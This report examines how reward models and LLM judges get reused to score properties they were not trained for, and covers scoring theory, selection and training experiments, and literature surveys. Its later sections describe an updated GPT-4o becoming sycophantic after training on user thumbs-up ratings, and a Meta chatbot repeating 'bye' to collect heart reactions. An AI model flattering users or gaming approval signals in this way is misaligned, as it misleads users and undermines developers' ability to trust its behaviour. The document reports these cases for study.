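# Off-label use of reward models and automated judges: scoring properties they were not trained to measure

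## What these scorers are trained to measure, and what counts as off-label use

Reward models and automated judges are machine-learning models that score text. Developers of language models rely on them because human grading is slow and expensive. Each scorer is first built for a fairly specific job; a reward model, for instance, usually estimates which of two replies a person would prefer. Researchers often reuse the same scorer for another job, such as judging whether a reply is safe, whether it is ethically sound, or how well a chatbot does on a benchmark. "Off-label use", a term borrowed from medicine, means reusing a scorer this way when nobody has shown that its score suits the new job. An off-label score may still be accurate, depending on what the scorer's training labels recorded and what evidence supports the new interpretation.

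### Four kinds of scorer

Reward models, also called preference models, come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that adjusts a language model towards replies that people like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual training method. Annotators see a prompt with two replies and mark the one they prefer. Developers take an existing language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number for the whole text, and train it until preferred replies tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Each label records which reply the annotator preferred, but not why, or whether either reply was any good.

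The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects those choices to scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are two replies to it. The left side is the probability that a judge who sees this prompt picks y₁ over y₂. The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, a number with no upper or lower limit. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, about 0.73 when y₁ leads by one point, and about 0.88 when it leads by two.

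The formula assumes that each reply has a hidden positive strength p, and that the first reply wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r gives the logistic form. Training then minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen reply and y_r the rejected one, so the penalty grows when the model scores the rejected reply higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. This makes it awkward to use a particular score as a cutoff.

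The term "reward model" also covers scorers trained on labels other than preferences. Outcome reward models learn from answers marked correct or incorrect, and process reward models learn from labels on each reasoning step. Both estimate correctness, and their scores have little in common with preference scores.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that the user prompts with a criterion and the text to grade. It has no grading labels of its own. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation. It instructs the model to compare two assistants' answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes other set-ups, in which a judge may grade one text, compare two or rank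 several, with or without a reference answer. The output may be a score, a label or a ranking, and may include an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

What an LLM judge is supposed to measure depends on its prompt, which varies from user to user. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of fluency in SummEval, a benchmark of summaries with human grades. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale, using a definition of fluency that concerned the quality of individual sentences. Of three later papers that tried LLM judges on the same benchmark, one used that definition with irrelevant additions, one used a new definition, and one used none. The scales in these papers ranged from three points to a hundred.

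A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained further on examples of grading. Each example pairs one or two texts with the grade that a person or a stronger model gave. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for scorers, includes results for several fine-tuned judges, including two from the Prometheus family. A fine-tuned judge's output looks much like that of an LLM judge, but its training labels record how the original grader applied a particular set of criteria.

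Developers train a safety classifier on texts that annotators have marked safe or unsafe under a written policy, often with a category such as violence or self-harm. The classifier outputs a label or a probability and is designed for pass/fail decisions. An unsafe label refers to a breach of that policy, and the same text may comply with another company's policy.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

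Psychologists and educational testers have long scored properties that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or mathematical ability. They call such a property a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this vocabulary to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argued that people in the field tend to confuse the construct with whatever stands in for it. In one of their examples, American hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care. The models they used predicted future costs of care, and users treated predicted cost as a measure of need. But patients with poor access to care run up lower costs than equally sick patients with good access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem. Reading a preference score as a safety score is the same kind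 of error, because the training labels recorded preference rather than safety.

Reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher who got 6 points out of 100 from a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Automated scorers easily pass the simplest version of this test, though they can still measure the wrong thing. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, and users can set an LLM judge's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero.

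Construct validity concerns that second problem. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide the evidence for it into seven components. The table gives an example of each component for a score that a user reads as a measure of safety.

| Component | Question | Example for a safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Obvious threats score as unsafe |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct, and only the construct? | It covers dangerous advice as well as rude language |
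| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | It matches careful human safety ratings |
| Discriminant | Does it track some other construct too closely? | It does not simply reward polished prose |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes that played no part in building it? | Low-scoring models cause more incidents in use |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out established ideas about the construct? | Safety training raises the score |
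| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | A filter does not silence one group of users |

Research on LLM judges has relied heavily on convergent evidence, usually a correlation with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that these ratings are often poorly defined. They also cite experiments in which LLM judges mixed up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. A good correlation with human ratings can hide this failure of discriminant validity. Agreement between two automated judges is even weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake.

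In psychometrics, validity concerns how people use a score. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose 1989 account shaped modern testing, treated validity as a judgement about the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. A report from the National Academies lists his six aspects of construct validity: content, substantive, structural, generalizable, external and consequential.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, follows the same principle. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, and it calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. In its example, evidence that a mathematics test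 places students in the right course does not justify using the same scores to evaluate teachers.

When someone interprets a score in a way that nobody has validated, Standard 1.4 makes it "incumbent on the user to justify the new interpretation". The user must give a rationale and, if necessary, collect new evidence. Results from similar earlier uses can provide part of the justification, and the drafters leave the amount of new evidence to professional judgement. Standard 1.3 calls for a clear warning to potential users when a common or likely interpretation has not been evaluated or conflicts with the evidence.

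Messick counted consequences among the aspects of validity, as do Jacobs and Wallach, but under the Standards a bad consequence counts against validity only if it stems from a flaw in the measurement, such as a missing part of the construct. Suppose a safety filter blocks one dialect more often than others. Under the Standards, that is a validity problem if the score responds to the dialect itself. If speakers of the dialect actually broke the policy more often, the filter might still be a bad idea, but for reasons other than validity.

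### A working definition

Use of a scorer is off-label when neither its training nor published validation supports using it for that construct or decision. This is a working definition and does not come from the testing or machine-learning literature. A use can stop being off-label once someone publishes adequate validation for it. Unlike the other scorers, LLM judges have no grading labels that could support a use, so whether a use is off-label depends almost entirely on validation.

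In medicine, a doctor prescribes off-label when she gives an approved drug for a condition, dose or group of patients that the approval does not cover. The practice is legal in the United States and many other countries, and is common in the treatment of children, for whom manufacturers have run fewer trials. Good studies support some off-label prescriptions, while others rest on little more than habit, so the term leaves open whether the treatment works. Similarly, this report calls the use of a scorer off-label when it scores a property it was not trained to measure, whether or not it measures that property well.

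The analogy is limited because regulators approve a drug's label after trials, and no regulator does this for reward models. The nearest equivalent is the model card, which developers publish alongside a model. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard template has a field for intended use. However, developers fill in these cards themselves and no one tests the claims beforehand, so the definition refers to training and published validation instead of the card. An approved drug has also passed trials for at least one condition, whereas a scorer may lack good validation even for the construct it was built to measure.

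A use can depart from a scorer's original job in four ways, and a single study may involve several of them.

A scorer may be used to judge the same property in a new kind of text. For example, a reward model trained on short chat replies may be used to score long reports, computer code or text in another language. Researchers do not assume that accuracy carries over; Lambert lists separate benchmarks for multilingual text, typos and the behaviour of AI agents.

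One kind of off-label use is scoring a property the model was not trained to measure. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Its developers had trained the earlier model on comparisons of answers to questions, summaries and responses to synthetic instructions, with no data aimed at safety. Revel and colleagues ran it on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues that annotators had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. They used GPT-4 Turbo to tag each text for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score. With the other features held constant, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text, so using this model as a safety scorer would have slightly rewarded harm.

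Using a scorer for a new kind of decision can be off-label. A reward model learns to rank replies to a single prompt, but a developer who blocks every reply scoring below a chosen cutoff is using it as a pass/fail test. *RewardBench* describes systems of this kind, in which a small reward model permits or blocks all the output of a larger model.

Off-label use can also mean giving a scorer a new role. *RewardBench* measures how often a scorer picks the better of two fixed replies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) records that DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0% on this test, or 89.6% with a majority vote over six attempts, about level with the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time. Based on that result, the company DeepSeek used the model's own verdicts as feedback when training it on open-ended questions. Fixed pairs are a reasonable test of a scorer used for measurement,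 but training is a harder test because the replies shift towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including its mistakes. People can also do the reverse and use a reward model built for training as a measurement tool.

### A borderline case: one reward model, two properties

Pant (2025) did this in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, which compared four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the original, one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), and one trained with SFT and then DPO. In SFT, the model learns to imitate preferred replies. DPO trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. All the training data came from HH-RLHF.

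Pant graded both safety and helpfulness with a reward model from OpenAssistant. Each version answered 50 prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF that contained the words "kill", "murder" or "rape", and 50 prompts from the helpfulness part. Pant counted a reply to the first set as harmful if it scored below −3 and a reply to the second set as helpful if it scored above −2, choosing both cutoffs by inspecting samples.

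| Version | Harmless replies | Helpful replies | Mean score, harmful prompts | Mean score, helpful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 22% | −3.60 | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | −3.52 | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | −3.58 | −2.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | −3.68 | −1.15 |

There is a good case for calling this use on-label, because the score partly reflects harmlessness. Pant chose the scorer because its training data included HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons of harmlessness. It is apparently the later of the two OpenAssistant models that Revel and colleagues examined. In their regression, the extra training raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered the effect of eloquent writing from 1.40 to 0.81. Agreement with the human choices in HH-RLHF rose from 57% to 74% of pairs. On *RewardBench*, the model that Pant used picks the better reply in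 75.1% of safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The later model still ranked 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs against the annotators' choice, even though it had trained on that dataset. Noisy labels explain some of these disagreements, since GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the annotators on most of the pairs that both reward models got wrong. The more important problem for Pant's purpose is that the score combines everything the annotators cared about into one number. A reply can lose points because it is dangerous, clumsy, or misses the question, and the score does not show which.

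If both cutoffs were applied to the same reply, a score above −2 would mark it as harmless and helpful, a score between −3 and −2 as harmless and unhelpful, and a score below −3 as harmful and unhelpful. No score could mark a reply as both harmful and helpful, yet clear, accurate instructions for poisoning someone are both, and they are what a safety test most needs to catch. The problem does not appear in the study because each reply was checked against only one cutoff. The two measures used the same scorer but different prompts and thresholds.

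The opposite error did appear. Pant reports that the original model often gave empty or irrelevant replies, and that these tended to get very low scores. An empty reply to a question about murder is useless but safe, yet it can count as harmful under the −3 rule. The term for this in the Standards is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning variation in scores that comes from something other than the intended construct.

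The results give little reason to trust the score as a measure of safety. SFT followed by DPO ranks second of the four versions by share of harmless replies, but last by mean score on the same prompts. Pant writes in the abstract that this combined method leads on every metric, but SFT alone produced more harmless replies, 48% against 44%. With 50 prompts, that is a difference of two replies, and the combined method beat the original model by one. The helpfulness gains are much larger and closer to what a preference score was built to detect.

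Compared against the four departures, this use is nearly on-label in its kind of text, although a limit of 50 tokens (word fragments) may have cut replies short, and partly on-label in its construct. The decision is off-label because the pairwise results provide no evidence about a cutoff at −3, and Pant left evaluation by human annotators to future work. The scorer's role has also changed from training to measuring.

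Other developers have trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm. PKU-Alignment, a group at Peking University, trained one of each. On *RewardBench*, the helpfulness model picks the better reply in 81.8% of ordinary chat pairs but only 29.4% of safety pairs. The harm model does so in 61.7% of the chat pairs and 81.8% of the safety pairs.

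## Why a good ranking score can be a bad filter: theory and selection experiments

A reward model can correctly rank every pair of replies to the same prompt and still be useless for deciding which replies to block. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, whereas a filter applies one threshold to replies to many different prompts.

### Scores from different prompts

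Suppose someone takes a trained reward model r(x, y) and adds an amount c(x) to every score. This offset can be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the reply y. The predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ becomes

σ([r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The two copies of c(x) cancel, so every prediction and the training loss stay the same. Collecting more pairs of this kind would therefore never show which set of scores was right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same result for rankings of any number of replies. The probability of a ranking is a product of fractions built from terms of the form e^r, and the offset multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor.

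The paper also proves that the offset does not change the optimal result of reinforcement learning. RLHF usually rewards high scores while penalising the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. The optimal model gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every reply to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The offset also does not affect best-of-N selection, where a system generates N replies to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers could therefore use a reward model successfully for both jobs without noticing large offsets.

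The following numbers are invented to show what happens with a pass mark.

| Prompt | Safe reply | Unsafe reply | Predicted chance that people prefer the safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| B | −1.0 | −3.0 | 88% |

Both rankings are correct, but a pass mark of 0 lets A's unsafe reply through and blocks B's safe one. No other pass mark works, because it would have to be above 0.5 to stop A's unsafe reply and no higher than −1.0 to admit B's safe one. Adding 3 to both of B's scores makes them 2.0 and 0.0, and a pass mark of 1 then sorts all four replies correctly. The original and shifted scores have exactly the same training loss, so the loss does not favour the set that works as a filter.

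For uses such as safety gating, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. The simplest version fits a single rising curve, so a higher score always means a higher probability of being safe. This can make the probabilities right on average, but it keeps the replies in the same order, so A's unsafe reply would still look safer than B's safe one. Correcting this requires either information about the prompt as well as the score, or a scorer trained on absolute labels for single replies, such as a safety classifier.

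Annotators can also compare replies to different prompts. The offsets then don't cancel, and the labels give the model some information about their difference, c(x₁) − c(x₂). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons significantly improved reward models, especially when the replies to each prompt were very similar. The goal was to improve reward models in general, and the benefit for filters is an inference from the algebra.

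### One score for two properties

Scores that are comparable across prompts can still fail as a safety filter if they mix safety with something else. In another invented example, a scorer rates helpfulness and safety from 1 to 5 and combines them as 0.8 × helpfulness + 0.2 × safety. A harmful but useful reply rated 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety scores 4.2. A refusal rated 1 for helpfulness and 5 for safety scores 1.8. Any pass mark between these two scores would block the refusal and let the harmful reply through.

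A reply with the maximum helpfulness score cannot get a total below 4.2 here, however dangerous it is. The refusal would score higher only if safety had more than half the weight. Calibration cannot solve this problem because many combinations of helpfulness and safety produce the same total.

A reward model trained on annotators' choices may learn a similar weighting if the annotators mostly reward helpfulness, even though they do not apply fixed weights. This could easily go undetected on a general benchmark, because the blended score ranks replies perfectly by helpfulness when all the replies to a prompt are equally safe.

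### How comparable are real scores?

The algebra shows that training allows offsets between prompts, but not that real reward models have large ones. Because the same network scores every prompt, a feature that lowers the score in one conversation, such as an insult, will probably lower it in others. Scores could therefore be roughly comparable across prompts even though the loss does not require it, and we need measurements to find out whether they are.

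*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 948 single replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model had labelled each reply satisfactory or unsatisfactory based on the user's next message. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen satisfactory reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unsatisfactory one, even if they answer different prompts. Several reward models trained on pairs of replies did significantly worse than the paper's own model, also called WildReward, which was trained on four levels of user satisfaction.

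This fits the theory, but WildReward had an advantage. Its training labels came from the same collection and nearly the same labelling process as the test labels, although the test conversations were new, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the Bradley–Terry formula from that of the training data.

Other evaluations remove the offsets between prompts before measuring performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) also calculated ROC-AUC, but only after rescaling each prompt's scores to a common range. That makes sense for studying choices among replies to one prompt, but a high result doesn't show whether a single pass mark would work across prompts.

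*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports more direct evidence for one recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The model scored the same reply under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic detail, and it gave systematically higher scores under the white and male versions. With a pass mark, the same reply could pass for one user and fail for another. Replies also received a bonus under the version of the prompt that had produced them, so the difference was not entirely a fixed offset. Unlike an offset, this bonus can change the ranking of replies to a single prompt, so it can affect training too.

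This model is strong by ranking standards. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that it picked the right reply out of four for 94.0% of safety prompts. That result is good evidence for using the model to choose between replies, but it would not have revealed the demographic difference.

Calibrating a judge may not take many labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes an LLM judge calibrated with about a hundred labels, whose probabilities stayed accurate while another model trained on them. The trained model gained 4.65 points on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, as much as it gained when trained with the answer key. The calibration did not hold on problems that the model usually got wrong. A safety filter calibrated on ordinary requests might also be poorly calibrated on difficult ones, although this experiment covered only mathematics.

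### Choosing the best of several replies

A scorer can also fail in the opposite direction. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied an LLM judge whose scores agreed moderately well with reference labels overall but were poor at picking the best reply to a given prompt. The judge scored the general quality of a reply in both cases, and only the decision based on those scores changed.

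The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four replies from versions of Meta's Llama models, and each reply came with a reference quality score between 0 and 1. GPT-5 graded every reply separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg kept the one with the highest grade, breaking ties at random. The main measure of success was recovery:

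recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best replies − quality of random picks)

A judge that always picks the best reply has a recovery of 100%, and one that does no better than chance has 0%. Landesberg gives the example of four replies with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking at random gives an average quality of about 0.74, and a recovery of 21% would raise that only to about 0.78.

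GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, which many developers would find acceptable. Recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

The judge's scores and the reference scores agreed mostly on which prompts had good replies in general. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. An overall correlation combines agreement between prompts with agreement within them, in proportion to these shares. Based on the published figures, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest doesn't help in choosing a reply, because it applies equally to all four candidates.

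Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two replies to the same prompt tied in about 67% of comparisons. The results also depended heavily on which replies were tested. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four.

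Five judges then graded a smaller sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge in the table. It also ranked all five judges correctly by recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Overall agreement may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between judges even when it exaggerates how useful each one will be, though five judges are too few to establish a rule.

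The gap was also smaller where prompts differed less. On 512 mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong, only 30% of the variance in the reference labels was between prompts. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

Calibration did not improve selection. Fitting a rising curve to each judge's scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. This matches the theory, since a rising curve cannot reverse the order of two replies.

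Landesberg's main remedy was to show the judge two replies together and ask which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Five hundred of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad reply, and these inflated recovery, but both methods judged the same pairs.

The improvement did not carry over to a stricter test with four replies per prompt and all six comparisons. Over 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% when it scored replies separately and 12.3% when it compared them. Over 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% with separate scoring and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery is so far above its 21.0% in the main experiment that the setting clearly matters. Landesberg recommends testing a judge on the kind of choice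 it will actually make, with candidates of similar quality, and reporting recovery and ties alongside correlations. In the main setting, 50% recovery would require a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42.

The reference scores are only a proxy for quality. The experiments used fixed judges to select finished replies and did not train a model on the judges' scores.

### From benchmark accuracy to training results

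Malik and colleagues examined both selection and training. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas a reward model must find the one correct reply among four, so random guessing scores 25%. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model chooses among replies to the same prompt, unlike the overall correlation that Landesberg criticised.

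Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark accuracy predicted success at best-of-N selection. They generated 16 replies to each prompt from seven other evaluations and used each of 113 reward models to select among them. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the replies it selected, so the benchmark provides good evidence for this use. The correlation was weaker for some individual tasks, including one on following precise instructions.

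Training results were harder to predict from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the language model writes new replies during training and adjusts towards those the reward model scores highly. The starting model averaged 54.1 across nine evaluations, and a comparable model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poorer results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the language model to about the DPO model's average.

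Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse when used to train a language model. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different base models or were trained on different prompts. Some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model at all. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but "not sufficient", and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

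Frick and colleagues had earlier used human votes to test nine popular reward models. They used each one to select preferred and rejected replies for 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on those selections with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models. Five of the nine scored higher than the original Llama model, and the other four scored slightly lower, within the margin of error.

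A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of replies that people had compared predicted these results best. Its ability to rank 20 existing chatbots correctly had almost no correlation with the results. A scorer could therefore work well for a leaderboard and still be a poor choice for training. Among these nine models, scores on the original *RewardBench*, the test that DeepSeek had relied on, correlated negatively with the results. Nine is a small sample, and the study covered only one base model and one training method.

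### User approval as a training signal: GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rewarding the model for a thumbs-up treats it as a measure of whether the reply was good, but it only records that the user liked the reply at the time.

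OpenAI's account partly supports this diagnosis. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift towards them. But it called this an early assessment and said that other changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data, may have contributed. It published no comparison with a version trained without the user ratings, so its account does not show how large their effect was. OpenAI also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

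In a more controlled test of the same idea, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji, known as a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying the weight on this score while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

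| Weight on Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Training on the score produced replies that earned hearts without being more useful, even though the score predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly on the score, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their results support the general mechanism but not OpenAI's specific explanation.

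They did find that the Love score sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being turned down. Peng and colleagues had the same problem when training WildReward on users' reactions. Out of roughly 186,000 training examples, they corrected about 572 labels where a user had complained about a justified refusal. With those corrections, the smaller version of WildReward scored the refusal higher in 90.4% of test pairs where refusing was right, compared with only 28.5% without them.

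OpenAI's checks before it released the GPT-4o update had a related weakness. The update did well in live tests with a small group of users, which relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures could confirm that users liked the new model, but they were poorly suited to revealing that it had become too eager to please. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have backed up their doubts. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well.

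## How often scorers are reused, and how often the reuse is checked: surveys of papers and documentation

Many published papers that rely on an LLM judge never compare its scores with human ratings, which is a simpler gap than OpenAI's missing sycophancy test. Several surveys from 2026 show how common this is in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Their figures cover how often judges are used and validated, which is related to off-label use but not the same.

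### The spread of LLM judges

The largest of these surveys is *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), where NLG stands for natural language generation. Yang and colleagues collected 14,171 papers published at four NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with open-ended text, mainly dialogue, translation, summaries and answers to questions. Fewer than 1% of these papers used an LLM judge before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years, so LLM judges are now more common than human evaluation.

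The evidence on whether LLM judges are replacing human evaluators is mixed. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 433 (64%) also included human evaluation, compared with about 48% of the papers without a judge. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for year, task and conference, papers with a judge were still 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation.

A separate survey also points to an overall decline in human evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined papers on longer generated texts, excluding translation and code. Its published counts imply that 61% of these papers included human evaluation in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

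Yang and colleagues had three open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, read each paper and answer four yes/no questions: whether it concerned text generation, and whether it used automatic metrics, LLM judges or human evaluation. For each "yes", the model had to quote a supporting passage and list details such as the judge's name and criteria. The team took the majority answer to each question, and a fourth model then checked it against the paper. They dropped classification tasks and tasks with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, and kept the 30 most common of the rest.

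Eleven researchers checked the models' answers on 110 papers. Two people read each paper and a third settled any disagreement. The models' answers about the use of LLM judges matched the human answers for 95% of papers, and their answers about human evaluation matched for 90%. The two human readers agreed with each other about as often, for 89% and 92% of papers respectively. The models missed no papers that used a judge, but 16% of the papers they flagged did not use one. The later filtering by task probably removed some of these, but the 46% figure may still be slightly high.

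### How many users check their judge

Yang and colleagues highlight that 16% of all text-generation papers in 2025, and fewer than 8% overall, validated a judge. Both denominators include papers that never used a judge and so had nothing to validate. Among papers that used one, the share that validated it is much higher.

| Papers included | Papers that compared the judge with human ratings | Share |
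|---|---|---|
| All text-generation papers, 2020–2025 | 254 of 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers using an LLM judge | 254 of 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers using an LLM judge and human evaluation | 254 of 433 | 58.7% |
| All text-generation papers, 2025 only | – | 16% |
| Papers using an LLM judge, 2025 only | – | about 35% |

The last figure is 16% divided by 46%, so roughly a third of the papers that used a judge in 2025 reported checking it against people.

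Of the other 425 papers that used a judge, 246 had no human evaluation. The remaining 179 had both human and automated evaluation but did not compare them. About three-quarters of these had human and automated ratings for at least one shared criterion, so they already had ratings that could have been used to check the judge.

These counts are approximate because what counts as validation is not always obvious. Nine researchers reviewed 90 papers to test this part of the survey. Two people reading the same paper agreed only 75.6% of the time on whether it validated its judge, while the automatic answer matched their merged labels 88.9% of the time. A "yes" also means only that someone made a comparison, and the judge may have done badly in it.

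### A check on one property may not cover another

How well LLM judges agree with people depends on the property they score. Yang and colleagues collected published results by hand from 70 papers. The median correlation with human ratings was moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, it was around 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely from paper to paper. Agreement was also poor on how useful a text was for its task.

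These low correlations can have causes other than a bad judge. If nearly all modern language models write fluently, their fluency ratings will barely differ, and even small errors will lower the correlation. Human raters may also disagree more about narrow criteria than about overall quality. Still, a judge's good record on overall quality is weak support for using it to score fluency.

Mei and colleagues came closer to measuring this kind of gap. They read in full 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that included human evaluation. Half also used LLM judges, and about a fifth of those used the judge to score properties that no person had rated. The share is probably higher among all papers that use LLM judges, because this sample excluded those without human evaluation.

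The human ratings used to validate a judge may be unreliable. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers included the instructions given to annotators, and 46% reported how well annotators agreed. The median sample had 170 items, and the most common number of annotators was three. A paper can therefore count as having validated its judge even when readers cannot tell how good the human ratings were.

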